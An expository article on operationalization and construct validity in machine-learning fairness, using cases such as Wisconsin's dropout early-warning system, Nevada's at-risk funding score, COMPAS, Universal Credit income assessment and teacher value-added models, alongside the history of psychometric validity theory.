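# Construct validity and operationalization in machine learning fairness

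## Background: constructs, proxies and tested predictions

In research on machine learning fairness, *operationalization* is the choice of a procedure that turns an abstract property, such as a pupil's need for help or a defendant's risk of reoffending, into recorded values. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence and argument support treating those values as a measurement of the property. Psychologists, education researchers and political scientists have long used both terms, because much of what they study can't be observed directly. Schools, hospitals and courts now use predictive systems to help decide who gets extra teaching, who gets medical support and who goes free before trial. The terms matter in machine learning because developers train these systems on records of something other than need or risk. A system can predict the records well and still treat people unfairly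 if the records are a poor guide to the property the decision is about.

### A school district looks for pupils at risk

Suppose a school district wants to spend money on extra tutoring for pupils who are "at risk". Being at risk is a *construct*, an abstract property that people can't observe directly and have to infer from other things. The district has attendance records and grades. If it treats every pupil who misses a tenth of the school days as at risk, absence becomes a *proxy*, an observable quantity that stands in for the construct. *Operationalization* means both the decision to count absences this way and the rule that results.

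The absence record doesn't show why a pupil stayed away. The pupil might be ill, bullied, in trouble at home or tired of school altogether, as the American Institutes for Research points out in *Heeding Early Signs to Keep Students on Track to Graduation*. These pupils all get the same mark in the register, though they need different help and one with flu may need none. The record also doesn't identify a bullied pupil who attends every day.

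A district with several years of records can use a statistical model to combine many such proxies into one score. This is common in the United States. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) reports that 52% of respondents to a federal survey said they had some version of an "early warning system" by the 2014–15 school year. The paper studies one that Wisconsin's education department launched in 2012 to score pupils in grades 5 to 8. The system used more than 40 *features*, the recorded inputs from which a model computes its prediction, including race, family income, state test scores and school size. Schools saw the result as a colour next to each pupil's name, green for low risk, yellow for moderate and red for high (The Markup, 2023, *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*).

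The *label* is the recorded outcome that developers train a model to predict and later test it against. In Wisconsin, the label was whether a pupil graduated from high school on time. Data scientists also call it the target variable and, very often, the "ground truth", whether or not it accurately reflects the construct. They can seldom design it from scratch. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare and found that they pieced labels together from data their organisations already held, and sometimes swapped one candidate for another when the first proved too hard to predict.

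The Wisconsin system used two proxies. The state was worried about pupils dropping out, but the system predicted on-time graduation. The model's score, an estimated probability of on-time graduation, then stood in for a pupil's need of help. Perdomo and colleagues call the score a "concrete proxy for the subjective notion of need". A pupil who takes five years to finish high school has the same label as one who leaves at sixteen, although only the second dropped out. Perdomo and colleagues also blur this distinction when they write of pupils' "true risk of dropping out", since their data record on-time graduation. The score can also be a poor proxy for need, because a pupil who is nearly certain to graduate may still need help badly.

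### Training on some records, testing on others

Supervised learning, the kind of machine learning at issue here, starts from a table of past cases. Each row is a pupil, the last column holds the label, and the other columns hold the features. Suppose there are 10,000 rows. The developers might use 8,000 to fit the model, meaning that an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions are as close as possible, on average, to the labels in those rows. They then run the finished model on the features of the 2,000 pupils they held back and count how often its predictions match the labels. This test of *out-of-sample prediction* is meant to catch a model that has in effect memorised the first 8,000 rows, because such a model would do badly on the rest.

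Wisconsin separated training data from test data by time. Each year the department trained a new model for each grade on the five most recent cohorts whose graduation results it already knew. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21, for example, was trained on pupils who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. The models' predictions could be tested once the pupils they had scored were old enough to graduate.

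Perdomo and colleagues checked the eighth-grade scores of four such cohorts, about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97% of pupils in the low-risk category had graduated on time, compared with 83% in the moderate-risk category and fewer than 70% in the high-risk category. They also report an "area under the curve" of 0.80, which means that a randomly chosen pupil who graduated on time has a higher score than a randomly chosen pupil who did not about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

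That is a respectable result for a forecast made four years ahead, but it measures only how well the scores predict the label, recorded graduation. Training and testing both compare scores with this label. The data doesn't record need for help, so neither comparison involves it.

### Three ways to compare groups

A model that does well on average may do badly for some group of people. The usual check is a *parity metric*, a fairness measure that compares some statistic of a model's outputs or errors between groups. Three are common, and an invented example is enough to define them. In the example, a model has flagged some pupils as unlikely to graduate on time, and the school district now knows which pupils graduated on time.

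| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All pupils | 100 | 100 |
| Did not graduate on time | 40 | 20 |
| Of these, flagged | 30 | 15 |
| Graduated on time | 60 | 80 |
| Of these, flagged | 6 | 8 |
| Flagged in total | 36 | 23 |

*Equal selection rates* means that the model flags the same share of pupils in each group. Here the rates are unequal, because the model flags 36% of group A and 23% of group B.

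*Equal error rates*, also known as error-rate balance or equalized odds, means that the model makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in both groups. The model meets this criterion because it misses a quarter of the non-graduates in each group (10 of 40 in A and 5 of 20 in B) and wrongly flags a tenth of the graduates in each (6 of 60 in A and 8 of 80 in B).

*Predictive parity* requires that the same share of flagged pupils in each group go on to miss graduation. The share is 30 of 36 (83%) in group A and 15 of 23 (65%) in group B, so the model does not meet this criterion.

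The same set of flags passes one check and fails two because more pupils in group A failed to graduate, and that difference must affect at least one of the checks. The failures don't mean that anything unusual has happened inside the model.

*Predicting Early Dropout* (Karimi-Haghighi, Hernández-Leo and colleagues, 2021) examined errors in a model of undergraduate dropout and reported that the chance of missing a student who later dropped out was similar across groups. For a model that gives a score instead of a flag, the equivalent of predictive parity is that a given score goes with the same outcome rate in every group. Wisconsin's scores did not meet this requirement. White pupils with a score of around 0.35 graduated on time about 80% of the time, while the score that went with the same rate among non-white pupils was close to 0.6. Since a low score meant high risk, a counsellor who started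 with the lowest scores would have reached white pupils before non-white pupils who were in just as much danger of not graduating.

Selection rates are the easiest of these statistics to get, because they require no labels. Nevada, the first American state to put a machine-learned indicator of need into its school funding formula, flags 46% of its Black pupils as at risk, 23% of its Hispanic pupils, 9% of its white pupils and 4% of its Asian pupils, according to Tanner, Krausen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator*. A flag can bring a district about $3,300 extra for the pupil. Whether the gap between 46% and 9% is a fault, and if so whom it disadvantages, depends on how need is spread among Nevada's children, which selection rates don't measure.

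Anyone who computes error rates or predictive parity uses labels and treats them as correct. If on-time graduation reflected need less accurately for one group than for another, a model could pass either check and still send help to the wrong pupils.

### Where the harm enters

Jacobs and Wallach (2021) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that many of the harms documented in the literature on unfair algorithms are direct results of a mismatch between a construct and its operationalization. Computer scientists tend to conflate the two, for example by treating a model trained on arrests as a model of "risk". Jacobs and Wallach write that doing so "elides the space in which fairness-related harms are most often introduced".

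*Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (Jacobs, 2021) gives the example of a firm that wants a tool to identify good employees and operationalizes "employee quality" as average salary over the last three years. Suppose the firm has paid women less than men for the same work. The salary records are accurate, and a model may predict them very well on held-out data, yet the tool will rank women lower in "quality" than men who are no better at the job. The harm comes from using salary to measure quality, a choice made before training began. Developers who distinguish salary from quality can ask whether pay has tracked quality equally well for men and women, a question that is hard to express once the salary column is named "quality".

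Jacobs and Wallach apply the same reasoning to the two best-known cases in the field, arrests as a proxy for offending and medical spending as a proxy for illness. They support the thesis with worked examples like these. They did not count harms by cause, so the claim that *many* harms arise this way is better supported than the claim that harms *most often* do.

Some unfairness has other sources, and Jacobs and Wallach acknowledge that the literature has identified several, including too little data about particular groups. Wisconsin's uneven scores are an example, because the problem was in how the scores related to recorded graduation, and both are in the table. Perdomo and colleagues point to statistical corrections that could help fix this without anyone having to reconsider what "need" means. But those corrections would not show whether a low chance of graduating on time is a good measure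 of need, for pupils of any group.

### An act and a judgement

Anyone who wants a computer to sort people by a construct has to operationalize it, knowingly or not. Construct validity is a judgement on the result, so developers do not choose between the two. Construct validity has several aspects, and Jacobs and Wallach insist that it is "always a matter of degree".

Nevada's school funding law first defined at-risk pupils by a proxy, without stating a construct, and later named the construct. Under the Nevada Revised Statutes, *NRS 387.1211* (2022), an at-risk pupil was one eligible for free or reduced-price school lunches, unless the State Board prescribed another measure. The newer wording defines at-risk pupils as the fifth "most in need of additional services and assistance to graduate" and leaves the choice of measure to the Board. In practice, the measure is a score from Infinite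 Campus, a school-records software company. Its model analyses about 70 data points on each pupil and predicts on-time graduation from the histories of earlier cohorts. The state then counts the lowest-scoring fifth as at risk.

The choice of measure determines which children count as at risk. According to minutes of the state's Commission on School Funding (2025), roughly 140,000 pupils are in "direct certification", meaning they qualify automatically for free or cheaper lunches because their families receive certain kinds of public assistance. The graduation score identifies about 60,000 pupils, around 74% of whom are also in direct certification. The poverty measure would therefore have missed more than a quarter of the at-risk group, and the score leaves out a far larger number of poor children.

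Tanner and colleagues favour an operationalization with an empirical link to graduation, arguing that it will target that outcome more effectively than a single demographic category can. They have a point if the aim is to raise the graduation rate, though they add the condition that the company's algorithm must actually identify the risk of not graduating. Educate Nevada Now, an advocacy group that would prefer direct certification, objected to the score in May 2026, when the state was still using it. In *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage*, the group reports a principal's account of a homeless pupil whom the school had worked hard to keep on track, and who did not qualify.

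The score may have been right about that pupil if "at risk" means unlikely to graduate on time, but it was almost certainly wrong if the term means in need of help, since the school was already helping the pupil. A more accurate forecast of graduation would not settle the matter, because the two sides disagree about what the forecast should measure.

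## Operationalization: how a construct becomes a number

Nevada could try to end the argument over its score by defining "at risk" as being in the lowest-scoring fifth and nothing more. Nobody could then complain that the score had overlooked a child at risk. The physicist Percy Bridgman held in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) that scientific concepts get their meaning this way: "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". For a physical concept, those operations are the steps someone takes to measure it. Philosophers call this doctrine operationalism or operationism. Few of them now accept it in so strong a form, and their reasons for rejecting it help explain what operationalization means today.

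### Bridgman's operationism

Bridgman came to the idea partly through his own laboratory work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). He produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had before him, and every existing gauge broke down at those pressures. He couldn't say what pressure he had reached until he devised a new way to measure it.

Bridgman also had Einstein in mind. Physicists had taken for granted that two distant events either happen at the same time or don't, without asking how anyone would find out. Einstein did ask, and found that the answer depends on how the observer is moving. Bridgman thought that physicists who insisted on a procedure for every concept would never make that kind of mistake again. Some psychologists liked the idea because it let them define concepts by things other people could check. Edward Tolman,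 who studied rats, operationalized hunger as the time since the last feeding, which any laboratory can measure with a clock.

Bridgman applied the doctrine even to length. A surveyor can measure a house lot by laying a rod along it repeatedly, but measuring the distance to a star requires a different procedure. Bridgman concluded that with "more than one set of operations, we have more than one concept", and that strictly each should have its own name. He allowed a single name for convenience where two procedures give the same results in the range where both work.

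By this rule, a mercury thermometer and an electrical one measure two different temperatures. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that concepts of length and temperature would multiply endlessly, and that science would lose the simple, unified account of nature scientists are looking for. Bridgman answered that scientists must show, rather than assume, that two procedures measure the same thing. This demand is fair, and it applies more strongly to school records than to thermometers. But it only makes sense if two procedures can measure the same thing, which the strict doctrine rules out.

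Donald Gillies, another philosopher, raised a worse problem: if the procedure defines the concept, no measure can ever be wrong. Yet people do find measures wrong, sometimes without having a better one. The eighteenth-century potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to measure the heat of his kilns, which would have boiled the mercury and melted the glass of an ordinary thermometer. Clay shrinks in great heat, so he built a scale from the shrinkage and converted it to Fahrenheit. By this scale, one of his furnaces reached 21,877 degrees. The chemist John Daniell objected that Wedgwood's figures put the melting point of silver at four and a half times red heat, when anyone who had worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts soon after it glows bright red. His objection, which drew on experience with fuel, draught and ruined crucibles, makes sense only if "temperature" means more than the amount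 by which clay shrinks.

Bridgman admitted in 1938 that equating meanings with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". A more modest version survived. The philosopher Uljana Feest, who has studied the psychologists of that period, argues that their operational definitions "partially and temporarily" specified how they used a concept. Tolman, for example, never denied that hunger is a feeling, but he needed something he could control that goes along with it. Hours without food will usually do, though a sick rat may go a day without eating and not be hungry.

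This weaker sense, in which an operationalization can turn out to be a bad choice, is the one that matters for fairness.

### Height: a true value plus an error

A *measurement model* is a statistical model that relates a *latent variable*, the unobserved quantity that represents the construct, to observable data. Writing down the model lets other people inspect the choice of operationalization. Jacobs and Wallach begin with the example of height, which hardly anyone thinks of as a construct.

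Even here someone has to decide what counts. Hair and shoes don't normally belong to a person's height, but they matter to whoever is designing a doorway. For a wheelchair user, sitting height may be the more relevant quantity. Once that is settled, the model for repeated readings with a ruler is short:

*rₙ = h + eₙ*

Here *h* is the person's true height, *rₙ* is the *n*th reading and *eₙ* is the error in that reading. If the true height is 170 cm and three readings are 169.6, 170.5 and 170.2 cm, the errors are −0.4, +0.5 and +0.2 cm, and the average reading is 170.1 cm.

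The equation is useful only with an assumption about the errors, usually that they are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and a fixed standard deviation σ. The average of *N* readings then has a typical error of σ divided by the square root of *N*. If a single reading is typically off by half a centimetre, the average of 25 readings is typically off by a tenth of a centimetre. With enough readings, the average gets arbitrarily close to *h*.

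If the first centimetre of the ruler has broken off, every reading is a centimetre too high, and averaging a million readings doesn't remove the error. Errors can also depend on who is being measured. Jacobs and Wallach cite research by Toma and colleagues on dating websites, where both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. If men add 2 cm on average and women add 0.5 cm, the profiles will overstate the average height difference between the sexes by 1.5 cm, however many are collected. Error in a proxy that differs between groups is called *differential measurement error*, and it is the kind that most concerns fairness researchers.

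### Socioeconomic status: two assumptions in one column

Socioeconomic status is a person's social and economic position relative to others. An analyst might use income as a proxy for it. That looks like one decision, but it takes two equations to write it down. Let *s* be status, *i* income and *r* recorded income:

*s = i* (status is the same thing as income)

*r = i* (the record of income contains no error)

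Together they give *s = r*, and the analyst can rename the income column "status" and carry on. Each equation can be relaxed separately.

A looser model than setting income equal to status is *i = s + u*, where *u* is whatever makes a person's income higher or lower than their status would suggest. Jacobs and Wallach mention a wealthy artist with a low income, for whom *u* is large and negative. They also give an alternative with no randomness, *i = 4s²*, under which a person with twice the status has four times the income. As long as status is never negative, this model ranks people by income in the same order as by status, so a programme for the poorest tenth would pick the same people. It changes the distances between them, which affects comparisons of group averages. A random *u* can change the order too.

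To relax the assumption about the record, write *r = i + e*, where *e* covers missing payslips, typing errors and cash in hand. Putting both relaxed equations together gives

*r = s + u + e*

Checking every payslip could reduce *e* to zero but would not change *u*, since the artist's tax return may be accurate. The income column alone is not enough to estimate *u*, because a low figure might come from low status, an unusual *u* or a mistake. Separating these requires other evidence, such as a record of wealth.

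### Universal Credit: accurate records, wrong income

Recorded income can mismeasure a person's income even when every entry is correct. Universal Credit is a British benefit for people of working age who are out of work or on low pay, and it shrinks as earnings rise. The Department for Work and Pensions calculates it by computer for a monthly "assessment period", which starts on the day of the month when the person first claimed, using the payments that employers report to the tax authority. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Hardship* notes that these reports give the amount and date of each payment but not the period of work it covers. The department in effect assumed *r = i*, treating the money received in a period as the income for that period.

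Danielle Johnson, a single mother, worked in a school kitchen for £472 a month, according to the Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020). Her employer paid her on the last banking day of the month, and her assessment period ran from the last day of one month to the second-to-last day of the next. In 2017, according to the High Court's *Johnson & Ors v Secretary of State for Work And Pensions* (2019), she received her November salary on 30 November and her December salary on 29 December, because the 30th and 31st fell on a weekend. Both payments were therefore in one assessment period, and there were none in the next.

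At that time parents on the benefit could keep the first £192 of their earnings in each period, and lost 63p of benefit for every pound above that. Applied to Johnson's pay, the rule gives these deductions:

| | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings, one salary in each period | £472 | £472 | £944 |
| Deduction from benefit | £176 | £176 | £353 |
| Earnings, both salaries in the first period | £944 | £0 | £944 |
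| Deduction from benefit | £474 | £0 | £474 |

The error in recorded income was +£472 in one period and −£472 in the next, so it averaged zero. That would have been good enough for the ruler, but it cost Johnson £121, because the £192 allowance applies to a single period and is lost if she has no earnings in it. Human Rights Watch reports that she told the court such months had cost her about £500 in 2018, which fits a £121 loss about four times a year. She also had to pay her rent in a month when the benefit was about £300 lower than usual.

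The errors were also systematic. They repeatedly affected people who happened to have claimed close to their payday, but not people in the same job who had claimed a week later. When Johnson asked the department to reconsider, an official replied that the employer's information was "accurate and timely". That was true, so checking the data more carefully wouldn't have helped her. The mistake was to assume that the date of a payment showed the month in which she had earned it.

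### Causes and components

Income is a single indicator of socioeconomic status. Analysts who distrust it usually add others, such as education, occupation and wealth, and then have to decide how the construct relates to these indicators.

In a *reflective* model, the construct causes the indicators. *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, an article on measurement in psychology, gives the example of mathematical skill, which causes a person's answer to a sum. With several sums, the model is *x₁ = λ₁c + e₁*, *x₂ = λ₂c + e₂* and so on, where *c* is the skill, each *x* is the result on one sum, and each λ measures how strongly that result depends on the skill. Because the results share a cause, they should rise and fall together, which an analyst can check. Removing one sum from a test of twenty makes the test slightly less precise, but it still measures the same skill.

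In a *formative* model the indicators make up the construct, as in *c = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + w₃y₃*, where each *w* is a weight. *Treating reflective indicators as causal-formative indicators* (2016) mentions organisational performance, which a researcher might build from productivity, profitability and market share. Dropping market share changes what "performance" means. The components also needn't correlate, since a profitable firm can have a small market share. For that reason *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* warns against judging such a measure by its internal consistency, which is how closely its items agree with one another.

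The reflective model of socioeconomic status assumes that people have an unobserved status that "makes them have more or less money, schooling, and prestige", as *Studying Socioeconomic Status* puts it. That is hard to believe of a nurse who inherits a house, because her status rises as a result of her greater wealth while her schooling stays the same. The formative model fits this case easily. *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* allows a reflective model if a researcher means an underlying social position and can explain how it produces education and income. Membership of a hereditary caste might be such a position. Some researchers combine the two models. *Health differentials in the older population of England*, for example, treats education and occupational class as causes of a person's position, and other indicators as effects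 of it.

For a benefits office or a university that wants to know what resources an applicant has, the formative model seems clearly better. But somebody has to choose the weights. If a points system counts a parent's degree as heavily as £20,000 of income, correlations among the indicators can't prove that weighting right. Adding up the indicators also doesn't give the total any causal power of its own. *Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020) distinguishes the bare formative model from a "structural" version, which also assumes that the indicators affect other things only through the construct. That assumption looks false for status and health. Money pays for heating, and schooling helps people follow a doctor's instructions, so a single status score would hide which of them improved people's health.

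Risk is harder to classify as reflective or formative. COMPAS, a tool made by the company Northpointe and used in American courts, scores defendants from one to ten for their risk of reoffending. Jacobs and Wallach list its inputs under criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency. On a reflective view, a defendant has a disposition to offend that shows in teenage trouble, choice of friends and drug use. On a formative view, these things are part of the risk. The two views differ on what happens when a defendant completes drug treatment. The risk has fallen if drug use was a component of it, but may be unchanged if drug use was only a symptom of the disposition.

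COMPAS combines its inputs in a regression model, a formula whose weights come from fitting it to the labels of past cases. The score is therefore built like a formative index, but its weights depend on the label, so neither view quite describes how it is produced. If the developers had used convictions for violence as the label instead of arrests of any kind, the same answers could have produced a different score. A theory of criminal dispositions may have guided the choice of inputs, but it doesn't determine what the score measures.

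*Treating reflective indicators as causal-formative indicators* shows that computing a score for an individual always means treating at least some indicators as causal-formative, even for people who hold the reflective theory. For example, if a police force starts recording minor offences that it used to ignore, a score based on criminal history can go up for people whose behaviour hasn't changed.

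### "Risk" as the name of the score

A strict operationist could reply that "risk" is simply the name of the score. There would then be no hidden disposition to argue about and no gap between construct and measurement, so the score would have construct validity by definition.

Suppose a judge keeps a defendant in jail because the defendant's risk is eight out of ten. In ordinary English, a high-risk person is one who is likely to do harm, but under the strict definition, the score means only that a formula returned an eight. To justify detention, the judge has to add that people who score eight go on to commit more crimes than people who score two. That claim could be false, so the definition hasn't closed the gap between the score and the likelihood of harm, as it was supposed to. If a rival company's tool gave the same defendant a three, the operationist would also have to hold that the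 two scores don't conflict, since each tool measures its own "risk", and the court would have no grounds for preferring either.

A less extreme operationist might define risk as the probability of a new arrest within two years, which is close to how COMPAS's documentation defines recidivism. This is an improvement because a predicted probability can be wrong, and a developer can check it against later arrests. But a court that detains people to prevent offences still has to show that arrests are a good enough guide to offences.

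Bridgman's own view gives the strict reply little support. He wanted a separate name for each set of operations so that nobody would carry the associations of an old word over to a new procedure. By his rule, the number should be called something like "the COMPAS score", and anyone who wanted to call it risk would have to show that it agreed with other ways of measuring risk.

The Universal Credit litigation tested a definition of this kind in court. The regulations required the department to base earned income on "the actual amounts received in that period", and the Court of Appeal accepted, with some reluctance, the department's reading of those words. Under the regulations, Johnson's earnings for the period were therefore £944, but she still won. The government's barrister conceded that the result was arbitrary and served no policy, and the court declared the method "irrational and unlawful"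 for employees in her position, in an order quoted in the Upper Tribunal's *JN v SSWP (UC)* (2023). Meers's *Fatally upsetting the computer* puts the number of people in a similar position at about 85,000. The department had argued that an automated system needs bright lines and that a fix would cost at least £7.35 million. To judge the definition, the court had to look beyond it to the benefit's purposes, which included making work pay.

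The department kept the definition and added an exception. Since November 2020, officials have been able to move one of two monthly wage payments that fall in the same period into a different one, and since August 2021 the computer system has checked for such cases automatically. Hall reports in *UC, wages and monthly assessment periods now*, published by the charity Child Poverty Action Group, that the system still misses some of them. People paid every four weeks, Hall adds, can still have two payments counted in one period and have their benefit sharply reduced or lose it entirely.

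## Construct validity: judging whether a number means what it should

A surveyor who doubts a ruler can compare it with a better one, and anyone who doubted the official figure for Danielle Johnson's monthly income could ask what her job paid. There is no such dependable standard for a teacher's skill or a pupil's need. A principal's opinion might serve as a check on a teacher's rating, but principals can be wrong too. A committee of the American Psychological Association faced the same problem between 1950 and 1954, when it tried to decide what evidence should support a test before publication. The committee introduced the term "construct validity" for cases where no dependable standard was available.

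### When no criterion is good enough

Two of the committee's members, Cronbach and Meehl, then worked out the idea in detail in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They start from the usual way to check a test, which is to compare it with a *criterion*, an independent measure that people accept as the right answer. For example, an employer who uses a block-handling test to hire workers is interested in job performance, and can check whether high scorers do the job better.

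A personality trait may have no such measure. Suppose psychologists suspect that patients who count the dots in a drawing test are compulsively rigid, and they use a psychiatrist's ratings of rigidity as the criterion. One patient doesn't count the dots, yet the psychiatrist rates him as rigid. The psychiatrist explains that the man was generally easy-going but leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Cronbach and Meehl see no reason to prefer blotters to dots as a sign of rigidity, so no one can tell from the disagreement which measure is at fault.

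Cronbach and Meehl instead propose testing many predictions, none of which has to be decisive. A theory of anxiety, for example, links anxiety to other constructs and to observable signs such as sweating. They call this system of links a "nomological network" (*nomos* is Greek for law). If a test measures anxiety, its scores should match the network's predictions.

They imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship.) That result fits a test of anxiety, but also a test of academic ambition. The scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Patients with an anxiety diagnosis score highest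 and psychopaths lowest. The scores have almost no relation to social class or career aims, which counts against ambition. Each finding might have another explanation, but it is hard to think of a single trait other than anxiety that would explain them all.

If a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the study may have been flawed. The failed prediction alone doesn't show which, so a researcher has to judge which explanation already has the most evidence. Anyone who revises the theory has to test the new version on new data.

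This way of working can produce a measure that is better than the original. People first judged heat by touch. Mercury thermometers roughly agreed with touch but were steadier, since samples of the same material always melted at nearly the same reading. Physicists later explained why mercury expands with heat, and by then nobody would have used touch to correct a thermometer. The network also explains how physicists can speak of the sun's temperature and a room's temperature as the same quantity even though they measure them by quite different procedures, something Bridgman's strict doctrine could not allow.

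Construct validation estimates how valid a test is, and the estimate is usually rough. Suppose theorists define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with an arithmetic test. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two tests have in common, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is unrelated to creativity. If the creativity test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory puzzle that requires some creativity, a tentative lower limit for the share that does reflect creativity is 36%. That share is then between 36% and 84%, a very wide range for a test that might be used to award scholarships.

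Cronbach and Meehl add that people can't validate a measure together unless they share roughly the same network. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean attacking others and a second also includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince the second that a test is valid and the first that it isn't. Nevada's dispute over what "at risk" means is of this kind.

### Traits and methods

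Two measures can agree because they use the same method. In a study from 1920, raters' marks for teachers' intelligence correlated 0.63 with their marks for the teachers' voices, which is too high to believe. The likely cause is a "halo effect", in which a rater who thinks well of someone in one respect rates them higher in others. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method, and argue that researchers can separate the two only by measuring at least two traits with at least two methods.

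Suppose a school uses both a pupil questionnaire and the principal's ratings to measure how clearly its teachers explain things and how well they keep order. The correlations below are invented. Those in brackets show each measure's reliability, which is its correlation with a repeat of itself.

| | Clarity, pupils | Order, pupils | Clarity, principal | Order, principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity, pupils | (0.85) | | | |
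| Order, pupils | 0.65 | (0.85) | | |
| Clarity, principal | 0.45 | 0.20 | (0.80) | |
| Order, principal | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 | (0.80) |

*Convergent* evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. Here pupils and principal agree moderately about clarity (0.45) and order (0.40). *Discriminant* evidence shows that a measure is distinct from measures of other things. Both correlations are higher than those between different traits measured by different methods (0.20 and 0.25), so the measures pass one test of this. But pupils' ratings of clarity correlate more strongly with their own ratings of order (0.65) than with the principal's ratings of clarity. Pupils seem mostly to report whether they like a teacher. With three or more traits, Campbell and Fiske also want the same pattern of correlations between traits whichever method a researcher uses.

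They searched the literature for tables like this and found only a few, with discouraging results. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy measured by a word-association test. A well-known test of "social intelligence" failed because its parts correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, and some correlated more strongly with ordinary tests of vocabulary and comprehension.

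Testing for reliability wouldn't have revealed any of this. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between two measurements of a trait made by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between measurements made by methods that are as different as possible. If a school district trains two dropout models on the same attendance records, even a close match between their scores is mostly evidence of reliability.

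### A property of the test, or of what people do with it?

Cronbach and Meehl write, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Later theorists built on this idea, but others think it was a mistake.

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) defines validity as a judgement of how far evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores and the actions people base on them. Messick identifies two threats to validity: a test may leave out an important part of the construct ("construct underrepresentation"), or its scores may vary for reasons unrelated to the construct ("construct-irrelevant variance"). The best argument for defining validity this way is that the same scores can be good evidence for one conclusion and bad evidence for another. We therefore can't judge whether a test is valid until we know what its scores are for. If a science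 test uses long, difficult sentences, for example, pupils who read badly will score low even when they know the science. The scores are then misleading about scientific knowledge, but they may still be a fair guide to who will cope with a course that demands both science and heavy reading.

Michael Kane turned this view into a working method. People who want to use a score set out the steps that lead from it to a decision, then look for evidence on the doubtful ones. Messick describes Kane's 1992 example, a test that places students in either calculus or remedial algebra. Kane listed seven assumptions behind using the test, including that the calculus course needs the algebra in the test and that the remedial course teaches it. Messick objects that Kane omitted the assumption that strength in some algebra skills makes up for gaps in others. Adding up the marks relies on this assumption, but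 a student with one serious gap may still fail calculus. A written argument can leave out the step that matters most, though a critic can see that it is missing.

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) return to treating validity as a property of the test. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Borsboom's dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, makes the same argument at greater length. Borsboom objects that psychology's networks are too sketchy to pick out one construct. For example, if intelligence is whatever goes with more general knowledge and less crime, years of schooling might count as intelligence. Borsboom also accuses the theorists of confusing validity with *validation*, the work of finding out whether a test is valid. The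 evidence a researcher gathers can support the claim that a test is valid without being what makes the claim true.

The best argument for this side concerns phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought escaped from burning things. *The End of Construct Validity* points out that if validity is the strength of the evidence for an interpretation, then measurements of phlogiston were valid until chemists refuted the theory. Yet the instruments had not changed, and there had never been any phlogiston to measure. By the same reasoning, the interpretation "this test measures nothing" could have excellent construct validity if the evidence for it were strong enough.

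Messick's side can reply that the chemists had good reasons for a false belief. Much of the dispute is then about whether "valid" should be used like "true" or like "well supported". Both ideas are useful, and people need the second when they have to act on scores before all the evidence is in.

The choice of definition does, however, affect arguments about fairness in practice. Borsboom accepts in his dissertation that, under his definition, validity isn't a matter of degree and doesn't depend directly on whether items are unreliable or biased. A test can therefore be valid even if it understates one group's ability, as long as ability has some effect on the scores. The definition leaves out most of what someone with an unfairly low score wants to know. It also fits badly with formative constructs, because a whole doesn't cause its own parts. Still, it is useful to ask of any proxy how a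 difference in the construct causes a difference in the record.

### A model that rates teachers

Jacobs and Wallach combine several of these traditions into a list of seven aspects of construct validity, with a test of reliability alongside. They apply parts of it to the Education Value-Added Assessment System, or EVAAS, a product of the company SAS that American school districts were using widely when they wrote. EVAAS uses changes in pupils' scores on standardised tests as a proxy for how effective their teachers are. In simplified form, its main model is

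*y = m + w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + e*

where *y* is a pupil's recorded test score and *m* is the average score in the state or district for that subject, grade and year. Each *t* is the effect of one of the pupil's present or past teachers, each *w* is the share of that year's instruction the teacher gave, and *e* is error.

Suppose a pupil lives in a district where the average score is 500. This year one teacher, with an effect of +6, taught all her maths lessons. Last year two teachers, with effects of +4 and −2, shared the lessons equally, so their combined contribution is +1. The model predicts a score of 507, and if she scores 512 the error is +5. In real use the effects are unknown, and the software estimates them from many pupils' scores. It assumes each teacher is average unless the data indicate otherwise, so the estimate for a teacher with very few pupils will tend to stay near the average.

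The main assumption is that test scores capture all of a teacher's effectiveness. The equation also makes a pupil's score depend only on teachers, apart from error that averages zero. It has no term for illness, hunger or a noisy home. If such troubles are common throughout one school, they won't average out, and the software can wrongly attribute the resulting low scores to bad teaching. The equation doesn't let a past teacher's effect fade with time either.

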